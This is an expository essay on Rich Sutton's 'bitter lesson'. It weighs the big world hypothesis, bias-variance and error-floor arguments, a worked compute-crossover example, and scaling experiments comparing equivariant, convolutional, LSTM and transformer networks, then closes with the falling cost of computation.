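In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says it is obvious that the world is more complex than any agent, because the world contains many other agents. In his earlier conversation with Patel, he applied the idea to employment, arguing that people become useful in a new job by learning about their particular part of the world, including what their colleagues like, and that nobody could have given them all of that knowledge beforehand.

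One objection is that agents will catch up with the world's complexity as computing grows. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives one of Javed and Sutton's replies, that more computing also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, so it has more to represent. The paper also contrasts their view with Huh and colleagues' "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality as they improve. If that is right, an agent trained in a good enough learned simulation might work in the real world without further learning.

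Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, try to make the hypothesis precise by placing the agent inside its world. Their construction works as follows:

1. The world is a computation that can run any algorithm and whose number of possible states has no limit. Each small part of it changes according to the same local rule.
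2. The agent is a program running in a finite part of that world. It receives inputs from its surroundings, updates its internal state and produces outputs.
3. However large the agent is, the world is larger, so the agent always has limited capacity.
4. The agent's goal is "interactivity", which means behaving in ways that are increasingly complex but still predictable from its past experience. An agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

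They also built a test to measure how much continued learning reduced an agent's prediction errors, compared with an agent that had stopped learning. Standard nonlinear deep networks did poorly at sustaining interactivity. Deep linear networks, which are mathematically simpler, sustained more of it as they grew.

The third step is hard to dispute, but it shows only that an agent cannot represent everything. The agent may not need to, because a task such as configuring VAX computers can be small even though the world is big. The fourth step depends on a goal that rewards continued adaptation, so it does not show that an agent with a different goal must keep adapting.

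The hypothesis also counts against any learned system that stops learning. It counts against engineered knowledge in particular because people are slower to correct mistakes than a system that keeps learning. The interviewer for Sequoia Capital pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers that had taken, and said they must have gone back repeatedly to fix differences between the simulation and the road. He added that a simulator built by people improves only after they notice a mistake, whereas an agent that learns its own model can correct it from experience. XCON similarly depended on its maintainers to notice and correct its mistakes.

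### Parts of the world that are compact

Some parts of the world can be described briefly. In *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?*, the physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark and the mathematician David Rolnick use this to explain deep learning. A grayscale image with a million pixels and 256 possible shades per pixel can take 256^1,000,000 forms. No network could store a separate answer for each, yet networks with millions of parameters (adjustable numbers) classify images well. They argue that this is possible because the patterns that matter in practice inherit simple properties from physics.

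Two of these properties are locality, meaning that things mainly affect their neighbours, and symmetry, meaning that the same laws apply everywhere. Suppose a formula needs one number for each pair of pixels that influence each other:

- If any pixel can influence any other, a million pixels form about 500 billion pairs.
- If each pixel influences only the four next to it, there are about 2 million pairs.
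- If the influence is also the same everywhere in the image, the formula needs just two numbers, one for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical.

These simplifications make learning easier, but they also make structure easier to engineer by hand, since a person can state locality and symmetry in a sentence each. This weakens Sutton's claim that symmetries are endlessly complex.

Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who similarly says that some problems, such as lattice field theory, are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and said the bitter lesson holds more strongly in fields where people know little about the subject or cannot easily put what they know into mathematics. These are brief remarks on Twitter by experienced researchers, and measurements of what symmetries contribute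 are better evidence. But Rezende's distinction explains why computer vision researchers kept convolution and dropped hand-written descriptions of objects.

Nielsen adds that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. People designed these systems, so they can specify exactly what the systems should do. He anticipates the objection that such systems are not AI, and answers that this defines AI as whatever is hard to do with hand-built methods.

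Sutton accepts part of the distinction. He told Patel that mathematics is different because it consists of working out the consequences of given assumptions, while "the empirical world has to be learned." In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said that researchers already know how moves work in games and how operators work in mathematics.

Compact laws can still produce an open-ended world. Lewandowski and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. With these rules, the grid can run any computation. In general there is no shortcut for finding out what a large pattern will do, so an engineer could know the rules perfectly and still have little idea what to expect from a particular grid. Similarly, a physicist can build the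 symmetries of space into a learning system, but those symmetries don't specify what is on a particular street.

The size of the world is a strong argument against trying to write down everything in it, but only a weak one against writing down its laws. It doesn't explain why a short, correct piece of structure, such as a symmetry, would become less useful as computers get faster.

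## Why built-in structure loses its advantage as computing grows

An assumption built into a learning system helps most when the system has little to learn from, because it rules out many wrong answers in advance. As data and computing grow, this benefit shrinks, but if the assumption is partly wrong, it still causes errors that further learning cannot correct. This statistical argument is one explanation for why a general method should gain more from a faster machine. Tacit knowledge and the size of the world could both make an engineered system stall, but neither explains why a faster machine would help a general method more.

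### Bias and variance

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, described this trade at a time of great enthusiasm for neural networks. They imagined training the same method many times, each time on a different sample of the same size. Its average squared error then splits into two parts:

squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a method's average prediction and the best possible one. Variance measures how widely the method's predictions scatter around that average from one sample to the next. Random noise in the outcome adds error that is the same for every method.

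Suppose the best possible prediction is 10. Method A makes a strong assumption, so its predictions depend little on the sample. They average 12 with a variance of 1, which gives a squared error of 2² + 1 = 5. Method B assumes very little. Its predictions average 10, but their variance is 9, so its squared error is 9. Method A is better even though its assumption is wrong. If both methods get nine times as much data, and this divides the variance by nine, as it does for a simple average, Method A's error falls only to about 4.1, while Method B's falls to 1.

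Geman and colleagues illustrate the two extremes by fitting a curve to 100 noisy points. A curve through every point has almost no bias at those points but copies all the noise. A curve chosen without looking at the points has no variance but is probably wrong.

Their conclusion was nearly the opposite of Sutton's. They thought that a training set large enough to teach a system to read any legible handwritten character, in any style, size or lighting, "exists only in theory". Researchers would therefore have to build the important properties into their systems.

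They supported this with an experiment on handwritten digits, stored as 16-by-16 grids of black or white pixels. They used a nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new image by looking up the most similar examples in its memory. When they measured similarity by counting the pixels that differed, the method did about as well as a neural network. It became significantly more accurate when they instead measured how much one digit must be distorted to match another, ignoring shifts in position.

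Their mathematics still holds, but they did not foresee how much data the internet would supply. They were also partly right about the need for built-in properties, since the networks that later succeeded in computer vision kept convolution.

### How a wrong assumption sets an error floor

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculate the lowest error a system can reach when it has the wrong symmetry built in. One of their examples is a digit classifier that has to give the same answer when an image is turned upside down. This suits 0 and 8, but not 6 and 9. Suppose that all ten digits are equally common and that an upside-down 6 looks exactly like a 9. The classifier has to give both digits the same label, so it gets all the 6s or all the 9s wrong, and its error cannot fall below 10%.

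The general calculation is similar. In each group of inputs that the system has to treat alike, every input without the group's most common correct label is an unavoidable error. The total share of such inputs is the error floor, which remains however much data or compute the method receives. Wang and colleagues prove that no network of any size can have an error below this floor, and that a flexible enough network can reach it.

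A nearly correct assumption does much less harm. If 6s and 9s each made up only 1% of the images, the same digit reader's lowest possible error rate would be 1%. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023) similarly finds that when data have fewer symmetries than a model assumes, the additional error is limited.

An assumption can also suit one task and not another. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, studied the tendency of standard neural networks to fit data with simple functions. This tendency depends heavily on the activation function, the small calculation each unit applies to its input. They had an algorithm design new activation functions for each dataset and compared them with the standard ones. The new functions barely helped networks sort images into classes, but gave clear improvements when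 the networks had to predict the class as a number from the same images. On 16 tabular datasets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new functions closed the gap.

### A worked crossover

A simple formula shows how a head start and an error floor combine:

error = F + A × C^(−α)

C is compute, and F is the error floor. A is the error above the floor when C = 1, and the scaling exponent α determines how fast this excess error falls as compute grows. If α = 0.25, multiplying compute by 16 halves the excess error.

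In an example with invented figures, an engineered method starts well but has a floor of 0.10, like the digit reader's, and a general method starts badly but has a floor of 0.02.

| Compute (C) | Engineered: 0.10 + 0.20 C^(−0.25) | General: 0.02 + 0.60 C^(−0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 625 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.102 | 0.026 |

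At first the engineered method makes less than half as many errors as the general one. Both improve, but the engineered method soon levels off and the general one overtakes it. This reproduces the pattern in Sutton's account, even though both methods get the same machines and nobody makes a mistake after choosing the assumption.

The crossover point is the amount of compute at which the two errors are equal. To find it, divide the engineered method's head start by its extra floor and raise the result to the power 1/α:

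C = ((0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (0.10 − 0.02))^4 = 5^4 = 625

If compute doubles every two years, it takes about 19 years to grow 625-fold. If it grows fivefold a year, it takes four.

The result is very sensitive to the floors. With an engineered floor of 0.03 instead of 0.10, the crossover point rises from 625 to about 2.6 million, which computing takes 43 years to reach at the slower growth rate and about nine at the faster one. A small difference in how accurate the experts were could therefore delay the crossover by decades. This might be one reason the crossover came at such different times in different fields, but nobody has measured the floors of the historical systems.

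It also makes the outcome hard to predict from small tests. At C = 100, the engineered method in the table still leads by 0.16 to 0.21. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) calls such a reversal a "scaling law crossover" and notes that the largest models are often too expensive to train more than once, so developers cannot compare both candidates at full size.

Naive Bayes and logistic regression, which Ng and Jordan compared in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), can behave this way as training data grow. Both methods sort items into two classes by adding up evidence from their features, such as the words in an email. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent of one another within each class. This is usually false, since an email that contains "bank" is more likely to contain "account" too. Logistic regression does not need this assumption.

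Ng and Jordan proved that, with unlimited data, logistic regression has an error no higher than that of naive Bayes. But the number of examples logistic regression needs to get close to its final error grows in proportion to the number of features, n. For naive Bayes, under some further conditions, the number grows only in proportion to log n. Going from a thousand features to a million would multiply the data requirement by 1,000 for logistic regression and by two for naive Bayes. They report that experiments on 15 datasets supported the prediction that naive Bayes does better with few training examples and logistic regression does better as the number grows.

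*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extended the mathematical result to tasks with more than two classes. However, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, Xue and Titterington (2008) used their own experiments and simulations to question whether the two phases appear reliably. Both kinds of classifier learn from data, so comparing them shows the effect of a strong assumption, but not how a hand-written program would perform.

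### Which steps are mathematics

The crossover follows by arithmetic from the formula and its numbers. More generally, if both errors keep falling towards their floors, the method with the lower floor must eventually have the lower error, even if its error starts much higher. Whether real systems meet these conditions is an empirical question.

The shape of the formula comes from experiments. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in every field it tested. Such results cover only the range that researchers could afford to test. A floor on the error is hard to measure because it lies beyond that range, and a curve that has followed the formula so far could still depart from it.

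The table also gives both methods the same exponent. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports that measured exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of the network's design, for reasons that theory only partly explains. But *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) cites experiments by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh in which the exponent did depend on the design.

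Another assumption is that compute can substitute for data. Geman and colleagues would have disagreed, because they insisted that the problem was purely the size of the training set and that faster hardware would not help. They were right about a fixed training set, because a faster computer adds no information about the world to the few examples Method B learns from.

More compute can help in other ways. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) divides error into approximation error, which comes from too limited a set of possible answers, and estimation error, which comes from too little data. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet add the error that comes from stopping the calculation before it finds the best answer. When examples are scarce, the total error depends on the usual tradeoff between approximation and estimation. When examples are plentiful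 but computing time is scarce, it also depends on how long the calculation takes. A faster machine can then process more examples, train a larger network or get further through the calculation in the same time.

The formula therefore applies to compute only if the supply of data keeps up, as it did in Go through self-play. Speech recognition also needed recordings, so cheaper computing alone could not have been enough.

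*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that a network with more adjustable numbers than training examples can do well on new cases, although the older statistical picture suggests that it should have a high variance and do badly. The flexibility of general methods may therefore cause less error than Geman and colleagues expected, which would make the crossover come earlier.

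### When the assumption is exactly right

Suppose the experts in the example made no mistake, so that the engineered method's floor is also 0.02. The engineered method's error is then 0.02 + 0.20 C^(−0.25) and the general method's is 0.02 + 0.60 C^(−0.25), so the general method never catches up. For the general method to match any error the engineered method reaches, C^(−0.25) must be a third as large, which takes 3^4 = 81 times as much compute. If compute doubles every two years, the general method is always about 13 years behind.

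The gap in error shrinks from 0.40 at C = 1 to 0.04 at C = 10,000 and 0.004 at C = 100 million. Users might eventually stop noticing it, and engineers might decide that the built-in structure was no longer worth the trouble. But an 81-fold saving is worth more money as computing bills grow. It cuts an $81 training bill by $80 and an $81 million bill by $80 million.

*The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2023) proves that some correct assumptions give a saving of this kind. It studies kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new case and past ones. Suppose the right answer stays the same when an image is reflected or given a quarter turn. Combining these changes produces eight versions of each image, and a method with the symmetry built in learns as much from one labelled image as it otherwise would from eight.

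The saving can be much larger. If the order of ten objects doesn't matter, they have about 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) finds that the saving approaches the number of equivalent versions as the amount of data grows, so it may be smaller when there is little data.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka show that continuous symmetries, such as rotation by any angle, can also improve the exponent, because the method has fewer dimensions to learn about. In their formula, error falls in proportion to n^(−s/(s + d/2)), where n is the number of examples, s describes how smooth the correct function is and d is the number of dimensions. If s = 3, going from three dimensions to two raises the exponent from 0.67 to 0.75.

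The engineered method's lead grows with compute if it has a better exponent. Suppose its exponent in the example rises to 0.30 while the general method's stays at 0.25. The general method then needs 81 times as much compute to match it at C = 1, and about 500 times as much at C = 10,000. The proof concerns data and one type of method, so it does not show that a large neural network would save compute in the same way.

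The engineered method can also lose its advantage if it has a smaller exponent. If both floors are 0.02 but the engineered method's exponent is 0.20, the general method overtakes it at C = 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. Reaching that level would take 63 years if compute doubled every two years, and 14 years if it grew fivefold a year.

The statistical argument therefore works only if the built-in structure is false or incomplete, or makes the method improve more slowly. This fits the survival of convolution in computer vision. But the explanation can be tested only if someone estimates how accurate an assumption is before seeing which method wins. Otherwise, it would be easy to judge the assumption's accuracy by whether it survived.

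### Slower evaluation and search depth

A chess program that only searches has no training data, so the trade between bias and variance does not apply to it in the same way. There, engineered knowledge costs time. Suppose a program considers b moves at each step and looks d steps ahead. It has to examine about b^d positions. The number b is the effective branching factor, which is lower than the number of legal moves because a good program can skip many lines of play without changing its choice. With enough time to examine N positions, it reaches a depth of

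d = log N ÷ log b

If additional rules make a machine s times slower to evaluate a position, it can examine only N/s positions instead of N, and it searches log s ÷ log b fewer steps ahead, where b is the factor by which the number of positions grows with each step. With b = 6, a tenfold slowdown shortens the search by about 1.3 steps. A machine that could have examined 1,000 positions searches 2.6 steps ahead instead of 3.9, and one that could have examined 200 million searches 9.4 steps ahead instead of 10.7.

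Evaluating the rules shortens the search by the same 1.3 steps on both machines, so this slowdown cannot by itself explain why chess knowledge lost its value as computers improved. If an extra step matters less to a program that searches ten steps ahead than to one that searches three, the slowdown does less harm on the faster machine.

The explanation also works only if deeper search makes the rules less useful. This is plausible for rules about immediate dangers. A program that cannot search two steps ahead benefits from a warning that its queen is open to attack, but one that searches far enough to find the capture does not need it. A rule about a weakness that will matter in 30 moves should stay useful much longer as search deepens. The formula cannot show which kind of rule accounted for most of the experts' contribution.

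Evaluation also takes longer if developers keep adding rules. If evaluation time is proportional to the number of rules, and developers double that number whenever computers double in speed, the program never searches any deeper. Developers can avoid this to some extent, as they did with Deep Blue, which used special hardware to stay fast despite its thousands of features.

### Hand-built parts that depend on one another

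Sutton also argues that engineered knowledge makes it harder to use general methods later. This could happen if a hand-built part discards information. A speech recognizer, for example, might use hand-written rules to turn sounds into phonemes, and a second stage to turn the phonemes into words. If the rules give two sounds the same symbol, the second stage can tell them apart only by guessing from the context. Replacing the second stage with an excellent learning system would not restore the lost information. The developers would have to remove the phoneme rules, which they might have spent years writing.

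The right setting for one hand-built part can also depend on the weaknesses of another. A possible example is the half credit Deep Blue gave a rook behind a pawn that might move out of the way by capturing. A deeper search finds more of these captures, so a pawn still in place at the end of it may be less likely to move, and half credit could be too much. The builders would then have to adjust this value and perhaps others they had balanced against it. Deep Blue's roughly 8,000 features form about 32 million pairs that could affect each other.

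Logically, a system cannot use information it has discarded, but how often hand-built parts obstruct better methods is an empirical question, and there is little direct evidence about it. XCON became harder to change as its rules multiplied, but this is only indirect evidence because its developers were trying to maintain it, not add large-scale search or learning.

Careful design can avoid some of the problem. Geman and colleagues changed how their nearest-neighbour method measured similarity without having to change anything else.

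## What scaling experiments show about built-in structure

The statistical argument predicts a crossover only if built-in structure affects a method's scaling exponent or error floor, and not just its starting level of error. Researchers can test whether it does by training several designs on growing amounts of data or compute and fitting a curve to each design's error. The experiments below compare neural networks with more or less built-in structure. None includes a hand-written program, so they test only a mild form of the argument.

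### Designs that change only the level of error

Early results suggested that a network's design affects only the level of its error, not how quickly error falls as training data grows. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a paper from Baidu, describes training two kinds of network to predict words, using between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word collection of text. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the recurrent highway network both read text in order and carry a running memory of it, but their internal organization differs considerably. In both, error fell with a scaling exponent of almost exactly 0.0656.

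The Baidu team found a similar result in speech recognition, where it trained two networks on up to 11,940 hours of recordings. One began with convolutional layers, and the other used attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh different parts of its input. The exponent relating error to the amount of training data was 0.299 for both.

At that exponent, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data, compared with about 39,000 times as much for the language networks. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers measured error. For the same image classifiers, the exponent was 0.31 when they counted only the network's first guess, and 0.49 when any of its top five guesses could be right. This makes exponents from different studies hard to compare, so the useful comparisons are between designs tested on the same task with the same measure of error.

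The Baidu team concluded that researchers could test new designs on small datasets, because a design that performs better there should keep the same proportional advantage as the data grow.

The scaling experiments did not reach an error floor on any real task. Some error curves flattened, but only because the networks were too small. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of training recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Some of the historical systems that learned from data may also have plateaued because they were too small, rather than because they were built on a false assumption.

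### Designs whose ranking changes with scale

Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the Vision Transformer in 2020. It cuts an image into patches and feeds them to a transformer, a network that uses attention to relate any part of its input to any other. Convolutional networks, which build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels matter most to one another, did better than the Vision Transformer on smaller datasets but worse on the largest.

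The statistical argument implies this result for an assumption that is useful but not exactly right. Neighbouring pixels usually belong together, but recognizing a scene can also depend on objects at opposite ends of the picture. Convolution outlasted the other hand-built parts of computer vision, but the result shows that it could be replaced too.

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports a milder version of the pattern. It measures how closely a network's internal activity matches activity in the primate visual system, not how accurately the network labels images. Fully convolutional networks matched well even before training. More flexible designs needed more training data to match equally well, and with enough data the differences between designs shrank. The gap would shrink even if convolution's assumptions were exactly right, so this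 result does not show that convolution has a higher error floor.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including the transformer, several of its variants and convolutional networks. The best design changed with scale. If all the designs had improved at the same rate with scale, their order would have stayed the same, so the Baidu finding cannot be a general rule. But a change in the ranking does not necessarily favour the less structured design.

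### Symmetry

Symmetry allows a cleaner test, because researchers can know that an assumption is correct before they see which network wins.

A network is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way. For example, when a molecule rotates by 90 degrees, the forces on its atoms also rotate by 90 degrees. An equivariant network follows this rule from the start for every molecule and angle, while an ordinary network has to learn it from examples. Researchers can help it learn by adding rotated copies of the training data, a technique called data augmentation.

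*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar layout but is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in position. Both networks were trained on simulated scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. Each network had to predict the objects' positions at one moment from their positions at two earlier ones. The training budget ranged from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, and a physics simulator supplied practically unlimited data.

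The equivariant network's error was about half that of the standard network across the whole range. The standard network would have needed about 13 times as much compute to halve its error. The exponents were 0.236 for the equivariant network and 0.268 for the standard one, a difference within the uncertainty of the estimates, so symmetry had no clear effect on the exponent in this experiment.

In practice, the saving could be much smaller than 13-fold. Networks with the same theoretical number of operations differed by up to a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently.

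Brehmer and colleagues also held compute fixed and varied the amount of data. The equivariant network's advantage was larger when data were scarce, but a standard network trained with data augmentation closed the gap after thousands of passes through the data. A team with little data and plenty of compute could therefore do without the built-in symmetry.

The standard transformer also contained engineered knowledge. Brehmer and colleagues built into both networks the rule that solid objects keep their shape, which substantially improved accuracy in early tests. They also restricted half of each network's attention units to parts of the same object. The experiment therefore compares a network that has a lot of engineered knowledge with one that has slightly less.

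Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a larger effect on a different task, predicting a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. Calculating these from quantum mechanics takes a lot of computation. They trained four message-passing networks, which repeatedly update each atom's state using information from other atoms, on up to 34 million examples. The first network had no rotational symmetry built in, and the other three handled it in increasingly elaborate ways.

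| Network | How it handles rotation | Compute exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Learns it from data | 0.142 | 130-fold |
| EGNN | Uses vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | Uses more detailed geometric quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 6-fold |

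On the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's error is 1.3 times that of eSEN at 10^15 operations and eight times at 10^18. The engineered knowledge becomes more valuable as compute grows, which is the opposite of what the bitter lesson would suggest. The order of the exponents was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations, so the gain holds even when hardware speed is taken into account.

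They also tried training the unconstrained network with a penalty for breaking the symmetry. The penalty left the compute exponent unchanged, and training took more compute because the network had to process five transformed copies of each example as well as the original. In another test, they trained on only 1% of the data for 100 passes. Even with data augmentation, the unconstrained network fell further behind eSEN as compute grew, whereas augmentation had closed the data gap in Brehmer and colleagues' experiment.

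Existing theory does not explain such a large effect. A molecule with 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three of them. If the correct function has a smoothness of 3 in Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula, going from 90 dimensions to 87 raises the data exponent from 0.0625 to 0.0645. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured a much larger difference, with data exponents of 0.31 for the unconstrained network and 0.75 for eSEN.

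This could mean that the theory is incomplete, or that something other than symmetry caused part of the improvement. The four networks differ in many ways, including how many atoms contribute to each message. However, eSEN's exponent improved when the researchers let it use more detailed geometric quantities and kept the rest of the architecture the same, which suggests that symmetry itself contributed.

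The comparison also omits the strongest general alternative, the standard transformer, because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that training became unstable as they scaled it up. Their unconstrained network got worse when they made it deeper, so it may be a poor representative of general methods. A fair test would include a well-trained transformer.

Brehmer and colleagues' two networks are more alike, so their experiment isolates the effect of symmetry better, but it covers only one pair. Together, the studies give decent evidence that building in a correct symmetry keeps helping over the range they tested, and weaker evidence that it improves the scaling exponent.

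Some developers have nevertheless abandoned equivariance. Brehmer and colleagues note that prominent systems for predicting protein structures and the shapes of small molecules use ordinary networks with data augmentation. Even when the symmetry is exact, an ordinary network can be the better choice if it is easier to build and runs faster.

### LSTMs and transformers

Language models offer evidence about a looser kind of structure. An LSTM must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back directly at earlier words. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and transformers of up to about 29 million on web text.

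For both the LSTM and the transformer, the error in predicting text fitted a curve with a floor of 1.9. The error above that floor fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring this remaining error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

Most of the other changes they tested affected only the level. When they undid four improvements made to the transformer since 2017, the exponent fell only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.089. This helps reconcile their results with Baidu's. The LSTM and the recurrent highway network both rely on a running memory, so switching between them keeps the main restriction, while switching to a transformer removes it.

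The proportion of compute that an invention like the transformer saves therefore depends on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 20,000 in roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 100 at small scales. They attribute most of the rest to gains that grow with compute, chiefly from the switch to transformers.

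They also found that the gains from the changes they tested overlap. Multiplying the separate effects of the changes predicted a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold saving.

These results count against the Baidu team's advice to compare designs on small datasets. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention could even hurt performance at small scales and help only at large ones. Their curves for the LSTM and the transformer, extended to smaller compute budgets, cross at about 10^13 operations, a thousandth of the smallest budget used in the fit. If the curves hold at that scale, a researcher who compared the two designs below the crossing point would have preferred the LSTM.

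One weakness of the comparison is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's scaling exponent.

The result only partly supports Sutton. The transformer outperformed the LSTM by dropping a restriction, as he would expect. But the LSTM is also a general method, since it contains no grammar and no facts about words. The comparison shows that a network's design can change its exponent, a premise of the statistical argument, but not that human knowledge of a task makes the exponent worse.

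### Specialized structure that a system learns

Specialized structure does not have to come from people. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier work on activation functions to language models. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data, and the activation function strongly influences it.

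They first trained models on one kind of data, such as Python code or school mathematics, and let training adjust the shape of two activation functions as well as the usual parameters. They then froze the two functions, which take only 128 numbers to describe, and used them in a new model trained from scratch.

The experiments covered more than 6,000 models with 40 to 120 million parameters. The tuned functions improved results on all seven datasets, but the gains often did not carry over to other kinds of data. Functions tuned on ordinary language also helped with code, while those tuned on mathematics did worse than standard functions on both language and code. Functions tuned on scrambled text worked very poorly, so the successful ones must have captured something about the order of the text, not just word frequency.

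On a set of mathematics questions, the tuned functions raised accuracy from 86.2% to 87.0% in a four-layer model and from 88.4% to 89.7% in a 12-layer one. The benefit did not shrink in the deeper model, but both models are tiny by current standards. Teney and colleagues leave open whether it would last in much larger ones.

The results support specialization more than engineered knowledge. People chose which part of the network to adjust, but a general method found the right shape from data. This is close to Sutton's advice to build in only methods for making discoveries.

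Learning can also make up for differences in design. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from experiments with 430 small models. The experiments used meta-learning, in which a network practises on many related tasks to find good starting values for its parameters. In one task, models learned a simple concept, such as "red triangles", from five labelled pictures. Four designs, including a convolutional network and a transformer, averaged 64% to 72% accuracy with random starting values and 82% to 86% with meta-learned values.

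Practice on similar tasks thus gave the networks much of what a well-chosen design would have provided. But all four designs did badly on tasks very different from those they had practised. Bencomo and colleagues did not measure how these effects change with scale.

### How far the results extend

A small inaccuracy in an exponent has little effect within the range of an experiment but a large effect far beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves well past anything they had trained, to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023 training budgets. They estimated that at this scale, all the improvements since the LSTM reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, keeping the measured error at 10^16 operations fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. The conclusion that transformers gain on LSTMs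 as compute grows is much more certain than any of these figures.

Brehmer and colleagues' results are even less useful for long-range prediction. If their two curves are taken literally, the standard transformer would overtake the equivariant one at around 10^27 operations, 100 million times their largest compute budget. But their measurements are also compatible with equal exponents, in which case the standard transformer would never catch up.

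There is even less evidence on error floors. Brehmer and colleagues and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh set the floor to zero in their main curves, and Gundlach and colleagues used the same floor for every design. None of these experiments found that a design's assumptions had given it a higher floor, although a higher floor is why the engineered method loses in the worked crossover example. Such a floor could be mistaken for a poor exponent, because over a short range a curve that is levelling off looks much like one that is falling slowly but steadily.

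The experiments therefore support part of the premise. A model's design can affect the scaling exponent, and a roughly correct assumption, such as convolution's focus on neighbouring pixels, can lose its advantage as data grow. The premise fails for exact symmetries, at least at the scales tested so far, and remains untested for expert rules of the kind in Sutton's histories. Researchers could test it directly by training two speech recognizers, one with hand-written phoneme rules and one that learns from raw recordings, with increasing amounts of data and compute, and checking whether the first levels off at a higher error.

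## Cheaper computing as the driver, and how long it lasts

Scaling experiments measure how much a method gains from more compute, but not why more became available. Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which he calls the "ultimate reason" for the bitter lesson. That cost did fall enormously over the 70 years he describes, but since about 2010 most of the growth in the compute used to train AI systems has come from larger budgets.

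### The long fall in price

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated the cost of a standard amount of calculation from 1850, when people did it by hand, to 2006. Adjusted for inflation, the cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion. The calculating machines of 1900 to 1939 had reduced it only about fivefold. The rapid fall began around 1944, two decades before Gordon Moore proposed Moore's law and before the technology now associated with the trend existed.

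*Twenty-first century progress in computing*, by Coyle and Hampton (2023), extends the series to 2022. They separated CPUs (central processing units), the general-purpose chips in most computers, from GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many simple calculations at once. For recent AI chips, the research organization Epoch AI divided the total computing performance sold each quarter by the amount buyers spent on it.

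| Period | Hardware | Yearly growth in price-performance | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1980 | Computers | 45% | 1.9 years |
| 1980–2006 | Computers | 90% | 1.1 years |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 23% | 3.4 years |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 3% | 21 years |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 39% | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 21% | 3.7 years |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 49% | 1.7 years |

Price-performance is how much computation one unit of money buys. The table converts the logarithmic rates in the two economics papers to ordinary yearly growth. The measures differ between rows, so only the large differences mean much. The 3% for CPUs is an average over four benchmarks, one of which got worse. Without that one, the average would be about 9%.

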